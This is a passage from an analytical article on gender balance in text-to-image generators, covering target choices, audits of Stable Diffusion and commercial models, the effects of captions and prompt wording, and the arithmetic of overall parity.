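| Share in training images | 80 | 10 | Fails | Fails |
| Chosen share of 70 to 30 | 70 | 30 | Fails | Fails |
| No exaggeration | 88 or fewer | 3 or more | Passes | Passes |

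Generator A matches the workforce's shares of women and men almost exactly, but its average parity gap is 0.405. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 had almost the same gap, 0.403, in the EquiSteer tests, although those covered other occupations. A large parity gap is therefore not enough to tell whether a generator exaggerates a stereotype or matches the workforce. That requires comparing the generator's shares with workforce figures in each occupation.

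The four-point margin is also stricter than it looks. Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images per occupation. With that many images, a generator equally likely to produce a woman or a man would fall outside the margin nearly one time in five by chance.

FairT2I has a setting called temperature, T, that allows compromises between the workforce share and an even split. When it starts from workforce statistics, the target share of each gender is proportional to its workforce share raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1 this gives the workforce share, and as T grows it approaches an even split. At T = 2, the targets are the square roots of the two shares, rescaled to add up to 100%, which gives 73 women among 100 nurses and 15 among 100 electricians. The formula doesn't determine which temperature to use, so someone still has to choose it.

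### Whose workforce, and what a user would see of it

Sakurai and Sato themselves object to treating workforce shares as fair. They argue that these shares partly reflect discrimination and unequal access to education, so a generator that copies them also copies the results of that unfairness. A defender of using workforce shares could reply that reporting a fact is different from approving of it, just as a newspaper can print the share of women among electricians without endorsing it.

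But a newspaper reader sees the number, while someone using an image generator sees only a few pictures. If a generator follows the 3% target perfectly and a user asks for four pictures of an electrician, all four will show men 89% of the time. Most users could not tell this generator from one that never draws women as electricians. The workforce target is accurate over thousands of images, but for an occupation this lopsided, the pictures from an ordinary request will mostly reproduce the stereotype.

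Developers of an image generator used worldwide must also choose which country's workforce to match. Friedrich and colleagues mention using statistics from the country where the user lives. That would be more accurate for each user, but the images would be most unequal in the countries where work is most unequal. Image search already shows a similar pattern. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 52 countries. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey but only about half in Iceland and Finland. Across all 52 countries, those with greater gender inequality tended to have a larger share of men in their results.

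Whether a generator counts as exaggerating may also depend on which country's statistics it is compared with. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared five image generators with German employment statistics and found no overall exaggeration, while earlier work using US statistics had found some. The country may not explain the whole difference, because the studies tested different models and Klassert and colleagues could only roughly match their 151 occupations to the German sectors.

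Many prompts have no workforce figure to copy in any country. Kay and colleagues started with 535 occupations in US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, but could turn only 96 of them into suitable search terms. Some official categories combine several jobs, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", and others have no obvious everyday name. A workforce rule would need a fallback for these jobs, and for every neutral prompt that doesn't mention a job.

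### Whether pictures change beliefs

Much of the argument over targets depends on whether the gender mix in pictures affects what viewers think. Kay and colleagues tested this by asking people in the United States what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people sets of eight search images with an altered gender mix and asked again. The first answers were quite accurate. The second answers moved slightly towards the mix shown in the pictures, with a regression coefficient of 0.070 and a standard error of 0.024. Replacing eight men with eight women would therefore raise the average estimate by about seven percentage points.

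The difference between two realistic targets would have a smaller effect. For electricians, moving from the workforce target to equal shares raises the share of women in the pictures by 47 points. By Kay and colleagues' estimate, this would raise a viewer's guess by about 3.3 points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 5.5. For nurses, the same change would lower the guess by about 2.7 points. These figures apply to a single viewing followed immediately by a question, so they don't show whether the effect fades or builds up over years of exposure.

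Vlasceanu and Amodio found much larger effects for jobs that people knew little about. They showed 130 Americans image results for four obscure trades, including peruker (a wig maker). The results for each trade showed either nine men for every woman or equal numbers. When asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, people picked a woman 31% of the time after seeing the male-dominated results and 58% after the balanced ones. When they then chose between a male and a female applicant, they were roughly 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing the balanced results (a coefficient of 0.24).

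The two results are compatible. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, people's existing ideas about nurses and electricians influenced their second answer far more than the pictures did. Few people have firm ideas about perukers, so the mix of women and men in pictures probably matters most to viewers who are new to an occupation. Those viewers could include children, although neither study tested children.

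Vlasceanu and Amodio also tried sets in which 70% of the people were women, and participants then favoured women. If advertisers over-represented a group for a time, as has been suggested, their pictures might not only cancel out an old preference but also create a new one in the opposite direction, at least for unfamiliar jobs.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), tested a slightly different question, whether images affect people's views of occupations more than text does. In it, 423 people in the United States used Google to look up either images or news text about 22 occupations each, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Ratings were 0.06 further from neutral, in either direction, after image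 searches than after text searches, and the text group's ratings hardly differed from the control group's. An association test designed to detect implicit bias gave weaker results, with no significant difference between images and text.

This experiment shows that pictures of occupations strengthen gender associations more than written descriptions do, probably in part because text can leave gender out. But it compared images with text, so it can't show how much a balanced set of images would help.

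All these experiments used search results, which people may take as a sample of what exists. They might give less weight to a picture they know a program invented. But *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) points out that pictures from Stable Diffusion end up in videos, advertisements and business presentations, so many viewers never used the generator and may not know where the pictures came from.

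### Whether an equal target misinforms

One defence of equal shares is that a picture of a nurse is not a statement about how many nurses are women or men. This is true of a single picture, since male nurses exist and a photo of one is no more misleading than a photo of a left-handed nurse. The defence is less convincing for a generator's whole output, because the experiments suggest that people draw conclusions about an occupation from the mix of people they see.

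Supporters of equal shares can't claim both that balanced pictures weaken stereotypes and that they mislead nobody. If the pictures change beliefs enough to weaken stereotypes, they can also make people overestimate the number of female electricians. If pictures don't change beliefs, they do neither, and the remaining argument for equal shares is impartiality, because a neutral prompt gives no reason to favour either gender.

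For familiar jobs, the loss of accuracy looks small. An error of about three percentage points in someone's guess at the share of electricians who are women is unlikely to lead to a bad decision. The benefit is harder to measure, because thinking that few women are electricians is different from thinking that a woman couldn't be one. *An Image of Society* asked about something closer to the second belief: whether people would feel they belonged in a field after seeing search results with different shares of women and people of colour. Both the mix shown and the viewer's own gender and race affected the answers.

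On this evidence, equal shares are a reasonable default for an ordinary neutral prompt. The workforce share is better when the pictures are meant to describe the workforce, as in a school textbook that illustrates who does which job, because an even split would then misrepresent who does the job.

Setting a target share of women and men does not control how they look in the pictures. Kay and colleagues found that search images of people in the minority gender for an occupation tended to look less professional. They called this the "sexy construction worker problem" after the sexualised pictures of women they found for that job. Images can also skew age. In an experiment with 459 people, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025) found that searching for images of occupations strengthened age-related gender bias in people's beliefs and hiring preferences.

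### What people say they prefer

People's preferences depend heavily on the question. When Kay and colleagues asked how well a set of images matched the name of an occupation, people gave higher ratings to sets dominated by the gender that dominates the job. People also tended to choose the expected gender when asked to pick one image for a business presentation. After allowing for differences such as how competent the person looked, the odds of choosing an image were about two and a half times as high when nearly everyone in the occupation was of the pictured gender as when almost no one was. These answers favour a workforce target, or even a stereotyped one.

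Klassert and colleagues showed visitors to their website up to four images from each of two generators for the same prompt and asked which generator did better on bias, image quality and match to the prompt. Over one month they collected 459 of these comparisons, or 1,377 votes, and turned them into Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a higher number means more wins. For bias, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 came first with 1082, ahead of Midjourney v6.1 with 1011. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. With English prompts alone, the two were practically tied, with Midjourney at 1030 and DALL-E 3 at 1024.

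The votes don't establish that people prefer equal shares of women and men, although DALL-E 3 was also the only generator that drew them about equally often. Voters judged gender and ethnicity together, and DALL-E 3 had by far the most varied ethnic mix. With English prompts, 43% of its faces were classified as white, compared with 87% for FLUX.1-dev and 91% for Playground v2.5, the two generators with the lowest bias ratings. Ethnicity alone could explain most of the ranking. Four images are also too few to distinguish a generator that draws women and men equally often from one that draws 30% women, and nobody asked voters what share they wanted.

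Balancing may make images seem to match the prompt less well. Sakurai and Sato had twenty people score grids of nine images from 1 to 5. For occupations, the version of FairT2I that uses GPT-4o raised the average score for diversity from 2.79 to 3.92 but lowered the score for matching the prompt from 4.08 to 3.79. The method varied race and age as well as gender, so we can't tell how much of either change came from gender. Still, the small drop is consistent with Kay and colleagues' finding that some people see an unexpected gender as a poorer match, even when the prompt leaves gender open.

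### What each target does with people outside the two categories

The size of an equal share depends on the number of gender categories. With two, the target is 50 women and 50 men in every 100 images, which leaves out non-binary people. Sakurai and Sato's example has "non-binary" as a third category, which makes the target about 33 women, 33 men and 33 non-binary people. This would represent non-binary people far above their share of the population. That is a serious objection for anyone who accepts equal shares for women and men because each is about half of the population, but not for someone who thinks population shares are irrelevant.

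In FairT2I, a language model lists the categories for each prompt, so the target can change between occupations. GPT-4o listed three genders for 109 of 131 occupations and two for the other 22. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, listed three for only 13 occupations and two for 83. For the remaining 35 it listed just one, so an "equal" split means that every image should show that gender.

A target based on workforce statistics leaves out non-binary people if the statistics do, and the US figures that Kay and colleagues used record only women and men. FairT2I's temperature setting can't fix this. A group recorded as 0% of an occupation stays at 0% at every finite temperature, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The rule against exaggeration can't be applied to non-binary people either, because there is no recorded share to compare the pictures with.

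There is no reliable figure for the share of non-binary people in training images either, because researchers usually get their labels from classifiers with two categories. Human labelling can also lose the third category. Guilbeault and colleagues let labellers choose "non-binary" for faces in search images, but they did so in only 2% of judgements, and the researchers replaced those judgements with new ones until every face had three labels of "male" or "female".

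Only a share chosen by the user can include non-binary people without relying on official statistics or a fixed rule of equal thirds. But the generator may not produce that share, since Friedrich and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion responded unreliably to instructions containing the word "non-binary". Their four-point margin is partly meant to acknowledge that gender is a spectrum, but widening the acceptable range for women and men doesn't add non-binary people to the images.

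Counting the results is difficult too. Sakurai and Sato classified images by comparing them with pictures generated from labels such as "Latino non-binary". Their method classified 41 of 210 pictures of computer programmers from the unmodified generator as Latino non-binary, although the prompt hadn't mentioned gender or ethnicity. Those pictures resembled the generator's stereotyped depiction of such a person, so a target based on these counts would reward it for repeating the stereotype.

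## How occupational stereotypes set the starting point

A balance rule has to correct the generator's default output, so the first step is to measure that output. In audits, gender-neutral prompts consistently produce more men than women overall, and most occupations are shown as heavily male or heavily female. But for some occupations, figures from different audits differ by 40 percentage points, even on the same model.

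### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

The newest of these audits, *Newer Is Not Fairer*, appeared in September 2026 and covers 20 occupations and four generations of Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, the researchers wrote five neutral prompts, such as "a headshot of a surgeon", and generated 20 images per prompt with each model. Of the 8,000 images, 76.4% showed men.

The list has ten occupations that men have historically dominated in the United States and ten that women have. Women's share of the US workforce averages almost exactly 50% across the 20 occupations. A generator that matched women's share in each occupation would therefore draw about 50% women overall, but these models drew 24%.

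The average shortfall of women across all 20 occupations runs from 20 to 31 points. The paper reports a range of 20 to 46, but the 46 comes from SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) on the ten female-dominated occupations alone.

| Model | Men, all occupations | Shortfall of women, all occupations | Shortfall, female-dominated occupations | Average parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points | 0.289 |
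| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points | 0.315 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points | 0.325 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points | 0.291 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium draws the most women, but it adds them mainly in occupations stereotyped as female. The share of men fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in this model for female-dominated occupations, but only from about 96.5% to 95% for male-dominated ones. As a result, its average parity gap is no better than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though its share of women is seven points higher.

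Some of the largest shortfalls of women are in occupations where women are common. Women make up 82% of US social workers but only about 20% of those the three older models drew. They make up 48% of scientists but only 1% to 18% of those the four models drew, depending on the model. The comparison for scientists is loose because the official category includes both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%).

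### The disagreement over nurses

In the same audit, 35% to 42% of the nurses were men, depending on the model. Three other groups of researchers found almost no male nurses.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 1,000 images for each of eight occupations and labelled them with CLIP. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, tested 92 occupations on four generators and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini describe each image. Girrbach and colleagues used the vision-language model InternVL2, which agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 test photographs.

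| Labeller | Generators | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace (*Newer Is Not Fairer*) | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 65%, 60%, 58% |
| CLIP | The same three | 99.3%, 99.4%, 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1, Qwen-Image | About 99% for each |
| InternVL2 | Five FLUX and Stable Diffusion models | 96%, averaged over nursing occupations |

Model versions cannot explain this discrepancy, since three of the generators are the same in the first two rows. Prompt wording is also unlikely to explain it. Kim and colleagues used a single prompt, but Kolli and colleagues used 18 per occupation and still got 99% women. Image size may contribute for the newer models, because *Newer Is Not Fairer* ran all four at 512 × 512 pixels, a quarter of the area that SDXL normally produces. However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally works at that size and shows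 the same discrepancy.

The remaining possible source of error is DeepFace's gender labels. The researchers switched off the setting that makes DeepFace reject an image when it finds no face, so it returned a gender even for a figure seen from behind. Suppose nearly all of SDXL's nurses were women and DeepFace recognised only 60% of them. If it missed women at the same rate in other occupations, and never mistook a man for a woman, the true share of women would be about 39% overall instead of 24%, and about 71% instead of 42% in the female-dominated occupations.

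After such a correction, the images would still lean towards men overall, but the paper's more surprising finding, that 57.6% of images of female-dominated occupations show men, would no longer hold. The only evidence against such a large error is the researchers' own check of 50 images, which found two mistakes when this error rate would predict about eight. Relabelling the nurse images by hand would show whether the error is that large. Until someone does so, the figures for female-dominated occupations are the least reliable part of the audit.

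The two audits also rank the models differently. Kim and colleagues found SDXL the most balanced of the four versions they tested, with an average parity gap of 0.363, and Stable Diffusion 3 the least balanced, at 0.481. In the table above, SDXL is the least balanced and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is nearly the most balanced. Different occupations, guidance settings and labellers could all contribute to the disagreement. Neither audit shows steady progress from one version to the next.

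### Does Stable Diffusion 3 draw only female CEOs?

Kim and colleagues' introduction gives "nearly 100% female CEO" as an example of bias in Stable Diffusion 3, which seems to contradict every other audit. If this were true, a balance rule for that model would have to add men to its images of CEOs.

The paper's own results suggest the opposite. They list the minority gender's share of images for each occupation, with women as the minority for CEOs. Stable Diffusion 3's share for CEOs is 0.000, meaning none of the 1,000 images showed a woman. The minority label could in principle have switched to men for this model, but the researchers say they kept the labels fixed when SDXL generated mostly male teachers.

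*Newer Is Not Fairer* used the same public release of the model, and its totals also rule out a nearly all-female result. Across the ten male-dominated occupations, which include CEO, DeepFace labelled only about 50 of 1,000 images as women. Even if all of those were CEO images, women would make up at most about half of the 100 images for that occupation. The sentence in the introduction most likely should read "male". If so, there is no conflict to explain by differences in prompts or classifiers.

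### Activities, places and objects

Most audits test occupations, which are an extreme case. Girrbach and colleagues tested 575 occupations from US labour statistics, but also 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places and 500 objects, using prompts such as "a person and a pillow". The activities came from American crowdworkers' descriptions of what they had recently done.

For objects, the share of women clustered around 40%, and few objects produced only one gender. Occupations mostly sat near the ends of the scale. Women made up 96% of the figures in nursing occupations and about 1% in construction. Activities fell in between, with some strong stereotypes:

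| Activity | Women |
|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% |
| Shopping | 83% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Applying for a job | 46% |
| General work activities | 34% |
| Computer gaming | 9% |
| Mowing the lawn | 3% |
| Football | 2% |

A balance rule that acts only on occupation words would miss nearly all of this. "A person playing football" is as gender-neutral as "a photo of a doctor", but it produces a more lopsided gender split than many occupations do. Largely the same prompts produced more women in all five models, so switching between models would change little.

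Girrbach and colleagues could compare the images with the US workforce for 365 of the occupations. They counted an occupation as amplified if its majority gender had a larger share in the images than in the workforce. Depending on the model, this was true of 79% to 88% of mostly male occupations and 41% to 63% of mostly female ones. The counts understate the distortion in mostly female occupations, because such an occupation can count as "reduced" even when its images show mostly men.

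The setting of a picture makes little difference to the gender shown in images of strongly stereotyped occupations. Kolli and colleagues generated images of workers with no specified setting, in a fitting one, such as a doctor in a clinic, and in an unrelated one, such as a park or supermarket. Dancers were women in 98% to 100% of images and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%, with an average change of less than four percentage points between settings. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate stable associations, so the figures don't represent the average for all 92 occupations.

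### Commercial generators

Commercial generators look more even in the few audits that cover them, though none of the audits here includes one released in 2026. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports a small pilot with GPT-image-1, a 2025 OpenAI model, using 20 images for each of five occupations. Men made up 80% of programmers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners, 35% of nurses and all of the construction workers. The average is 70% men, compared with about 84% for the four open models on the same occupations. With 20 images, the margin of error for a single occupation is about 20 points either way.

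Klassert and colleagues tested five image generators on a broader set of 151 occupations. Of the two commercial generators, DALL-E 3 produced a near-even gender balance and Midjourney v6.1 produced more than 55% men. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 also produced more than 55% men, while FLUX.1-dev leaned towards women. Across all five generators, English prompts produced 14% women in construction and maintenance, 26% in technical occupations, 37% in business and 72% in healthcare and social services.

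DALL-E 3 also had the lowest average deviation from an even split, 0.195, while Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381. The study used only four images per prompt, so if the researchers calculated the deviation prompt by prompt, a generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would score about 0.19 by chance. DALL-E 3 may therefore have been about as balanced in this test as such a generator.

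FLUX's images look more gender-balanced overall than within individual occupations. Girrbach and colleagues compared a FLUX model's images with the workforce and found that the model exaggerated the majority gender's share in 86% of male-majority occupations and 61% of female-majority ones.

The choice of prompts also helps to explain why Klassert and colleagues found that image generators did not, overall, exaggerate gender imbalances relative to German employment figures. They used direct prompts such as "a photo of the face of an accountant", but also paraphrases such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" and prompts for groups. The paraphrases and group prompts gave more balanced results than job titles did, for every model and in both languages. The German prompts also include feminine titles such as *Buchhalterin* (a female accountant), which state the gender.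 If the German averages include those prompts, they make the generators look more balanced than they are on gender-neutral prompts.

### Training images and their captions

The training data is the most obvious source of the skew, but a model's output can be more skewed than its data. Kim and colleagues compared the shares of women and men in Stable Diffusion's training images with those in version 1.5's output for eight occupations. Women appeared in 41% of the training images of doctors but 8% of the generated ones. For technicians, the shares were 31% and under 1%. Averaged over the eight occupations, the parity gap grew from 0.23 in the training images to 0.40 in the output. This increase overstates the general pattern, because the researchers picked occupations where the output was more lopsided than the data.

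It is puzzling that a model trained to imitate its data exaggerates the gender skew in it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* traces much of this exaggeration to the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training data but only 30% of the male ones.

Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of them women, and that captions state the gender of 14 of the women and 24 of the men. The captions for the remaining 6 women and 56 men just say "mechanic", so women make up only about 10% of the pictures with neutral captions. A model that learned perfectly from these pictures would draw about 10% women for "a photo of a mechanic", although women make up 20% of the mechanics in the training data.

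To measure how much this explains, the researchers compared training images with the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 62 occupations. They defined amplification, in percentage points, as:

amplification = |generated share of women − 50| − |training share of women − 50|

They started with every caption that named the occupation, then chose captions that looked more like the prompts. Finally, they used the captions themselves as prompts.

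| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four standard neutral prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | The same four | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | The same four | 6.76 |
| Worded most like the prompt, without gender words | The same four | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
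| Those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

With the same prompts, better matching removes about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. Many of the captions behind the drop to 0.68 state the gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time, so that figure understates what the model adds by itself. The 2.05 for captions without gender words is a fairer estimate.

The mismatch between captions and prompts goes beyond gender words. Captions containing "president" often describe the head of a company or a local association, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" tends to produce a head of state. The calculation also leaves out occupations whose skew changed direction between the training data and the output, such as those that went from mostly female to mostly male.

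These results indicate that the image model mostly doesn't distort what it learned, but its output is still unbalanced. A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" produces a gender mix like that of the training images with gender-neutral captions, which show a higher share of men than the training images as a whole. The results are also consistent with the audits that compare generated images with the workforce. If the neutrally captioned images show too few women in an occupation, a model can reproduce them accurately and still draw a far smaller share of women than work in that occupation.

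As a remedy, the researchers propose rewriting training captions to look more like the prompts people use. If captions mentioned gender equally often for women and men, the images with gender-neutral captions would have the same gender balance as the full set of training images. But for an occupation with few women in the data, the starting point would still be far from an even split.

### Neutral prompts that sit closer to masculine ones

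The text encoder could also add skew. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, whose training data are not public, and the caption study could not separate CLIP's effect from other influences.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* looks for this skew with its sets of three prompts that differ only in "person", "woman" or "man". At each stage, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the "person" version and each gendered one. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way. The figures below come from one set of 418 captions.

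| Model and stage | Neutral and feminine | Neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, text embedding | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, after the last denoising step | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, text embedding | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, after the last denoising step | 0.767 | 0.790 |

The neutral version was closer to the masculine one at every stage and in the finished images. Objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned also showed this pattern, with those around "a person" resembling those around "a man" more than those around "a woman".

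Only the comparison of text embeddings could point to a cause. If a model already draws mostly men for "person", those pictures will resemble its pictures for "man", whatever produced the skew. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the difference between the text embeddings is 0.002, and it grows to 0.023 by the end of denoising. Most of the measurable difference in that version therefore arises after the text encoder has finished, which fits the explanation based on captions better than one based on the encoder alone. But a tiny difference in the embedding might have a large effect later, and the study did not test this by changing the embedding.

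### Guidance and the starting noise

If guidance magnifies the typical features of a prompt, it should magnify stereotypes too. Kim and colleagues tested this with images of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers, using 1,000 of each at five guidance strengths. Lowering the guidance reduced the share of the majority gender, but the images also matched the prompt less well, as measured by CLIP.

They got a similar result by adding random noise to the text embedding, a technique from earlier work on making images more varied. At each step, the program replaces the embedding c with a mixture:

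noisy embedding = √g × c + s × √(1 − g) × n

Here n is random noise, s sets its strength, and g rises from 0 to 1 during generation, so the early steps receive almost no information from the prompt and the late steps receive all of it. Every setting tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced the majority's share, and stronger noise reduced it more, but some of the pictures stopped matching the prompt. In SDXL, noise made the gender split among pictures of teachers more lopsided.

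Another of their experiments asks whether the starting noise already favours one gender. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew only 30 women in 1,000 images of CEOs, which could suggest that the noise patterns leading to a woman are rare and scattered. The researchers tested this in three steps:

1. They generated pictures from a prompt that stated the rarer gender, such as "a photo of a female CEO".
2. They added random noise to those pictures to turn them back into starting noise.
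3. They denoised the result with the neutral prompt, "a photo of a CEO", and counted the women.

Women appeared more often than they did from ordinary starting noise, and the rarer gender also appeared more often in the other occupations. Kim and colleagues conclude that the noise patterns that lead to the rarer gender form "minority regions", where many neighbouring patterns give the same result.

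If the added noise had completely erased the original pictures, the starting points would have been ordinary random noise and the share of women would not have changed. The share did change, so some trace of each picture must have survived. The experiment therefore shows that a faint trace of a woman in the starting noise can outweigh the stereotype. It doesn't show how often ordinary noise leads to an image of a woman, and the 30 women in 1,000 images remain the better estimate of that.

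In a related test, the researchers used a prompt naming the rarer gender for the first part of the denoising and a neutral prompt for the rest. The longer they kept the gendered prompt, the more often that gender appeared in the final image. Because the gendered prompt always came first, the test shows that early steps can determine the gender and that later neutral steps don't reliably undo it. Kim and colleagues based their balancing method on this finding.

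### How wording moves the starting point

Wording can reverse the gender skew for occupations too, as it did for Teo and colleagues' face prompts. In the caption study, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, with 500 images for each. A balance rule tuned on only one of these prompts would worsen the skew for the other.

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built a program that looks for such prompts. The search, first released in December 2025, uses a language model to write a prompt one word at a time, under instructions to avoid any reference to gender. For each candidate, the image generator starts a few images, and a simple classifier reads the network's internal activity to estimate which gender will appear. The program keeps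 the candidates with the highest score:

score = log(probability of the text) + λ × log(average probability of the chosen gender)

The first term keeps the prompt natural. Without it, a search can end in gibberish that no user would type. λ sets how much weight the program gives to gender.

Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Prompts for a doctor with "compassionate eyes" and a "warm smile" produced a woman 85% of the time. Words about technology, music and thinking tended to produce men, while words about crafts, gardens and libraries tended to produce women. Girrbach and colleagues found similar patterns for activities and objects.

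On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary prompts written by people produced 53% men, neutral prompts from the language model produced 69%, and prompts from the search produced up to 91%. The search looks for extremes, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about typical use. The difference between 53% and 69% is more relevant because neither of those sets was meant to produce a skew. A version of the model fine-tuned to reduce bias produced 49% men on the human prompts but 76% on prompts from the search, so a generator can pass a test on standard prompts and still show a heavy gender skew when users add detail.

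Other changes in wording hardly matter. Girrbach and colleagues replaced "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague" and found only slight effects, with no consistent shift across thousands of prompts.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* suggests that wording affects newer models more, but its evidence for this is weak. The researchers measured how much the share of men varied between five prompts for each occupation. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. However, each prompt had only 20 images. If the images were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split occupation, and much less for one that is nearly all male. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated a more even mix of men and women in the female-dominated occupations, so its figure would probably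 have risen even if wording had no effect.

The effect of wording seems to depend on the occupation. In Kolli and colleagues' study, the gender balance in images of dancers and mechanics hardly changed between a workplace and a supermarket, whereas attorneys switched from mostly men to mostly women. When a model draws an occupation as one gender 99% of the time, changing the scene has little effect. For occupations with a less extreme split, researchers need to test several wordings to tell which gender the model favors.

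### A second person or a pink hat

DALL-E 3's images are nearly gender-balanced when it draws one person, but it loses some of that balance when it draws two. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked it for pairs of people, one in a stereotypically male occupation and one in a stereotypically female one. Their score is the percentage of people whose gender matched the stereotype minus the percentage whose gender went against it, so 0 means no lean and 100 means everyone matched.

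The score rose from 10 with one person per image to 47 with two, which means the share of people who matched the stereotype rose from 55% to about 74%. The change came almost entirely from the stereotypically male occupations. DALL-E 3 went against the stereotype when it showed these workers alone, making only 35% of them men, but that share rose to 75% when they appeared next to someone in a stereotypically female occupation. The single-person figures are based on only three images per occupation, but a change this large across the whole list is unlikely to be chance.

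The same thing happened, though less strongly, when Wan and Chang paired a senior role with a junior one in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The score rose from 5 to 19. A developer who measured only portraits of one person would conclude that DALL-E 3 needed little correction, or even a correction towards men, but this would be wrong for the office scenes that many users want.

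Clothes and objects mentioned in a prompt can also shift the gender of the person shown. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen compared plain prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts that added an item, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In the text encoder, "pink" was close to their reference point for women, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to the one for men. They measured gender imbalance on a scale where 0 is an even split and values near 1 mean almost everyone is the same gender.

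| Occupation | Imbalance without an item | Imbalance with an item |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| CEO | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The average across all the occupations tested stayed at 0.69 because the increases and decreases cancelled out. The result for nurses looks very different from Kolli and colleagues' finding that the setting made no difference, but the two tests used different generators and added different details to the prompts. A supermarket has no strong link to either gender, whereas a briefcase or a pink hat has gender associations that can conflict with those of the occupation. A balance rule with a fixed correction for "nurse" would therefore be too strong for some neutral prompts about nurses and too weak for others.

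## When balance and faithfulness can both be met

Balance and faithfulness are compatible if the balance rule covers only neutral prompts. The rule then applies to "a photo of a nurse" and faithfulness applies to "a photo of a male nurse", so no prompt is subject to both. A generator would fully meet both requirements if it chose a gender at random, with equal odds, for neutral prompts and drew the stated gender for explicit ones. Existing methods can partly achieve this. Lin and colleagues reduced the average skew of FLUX.1-dev from 93.2% to 67.8%, with the wrong gender in only 0.2% of images from explicit prompts.

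Conflicts still arise. Someone may demand balance across all of a generator's images, including those for which users chose the gender. The system may misclassify a prompt that specifies gender as neutral, or the reverse. The balancing method may also be unable to change the images generated for neutral prompts without changing those for prompts that specify gender.

### Balance over all output

Let e be the share of requests that state a gender, and f the share of those that ask for women. If the generator honours every explicit request and draws women at a rate x on neutral prompts, the overall share of women is:

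e × f + (1 − e) × x

Setting this to one half and solving for x gives the rate that neutral prompts must reach:

x = (0.5 − e × f) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 ask for a woman, 300 ask for a man, and 600 state no gender (e = 0.4, f = 0.25). Parity requires 500 women, so 400 of the 600 neutral requests (67%) must produce a woman. Someone who asks for "a doctor" will then get a woman two times out of three because more of the other users asked for men than for women.

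Suppose 600 requests state a gender and only 60 of them ask for a woman (e = 0.6, f = 0.1). The formula gives 110%, which is impossible. The other 540 ask for a man, which is more than half of the total, so even if every neutral prompt produced a woman, there would be only 460 women. The service could reach parity only by overriding at least 40 requests for a man.

An image generator can produce equal numbers of men and women overall without overriding any user's request, as long as neither gender is explicitly requested in more than half of all prompts. But when the overall split is even, the images from neutral prompts are evenly split only if the explicit requests are too.

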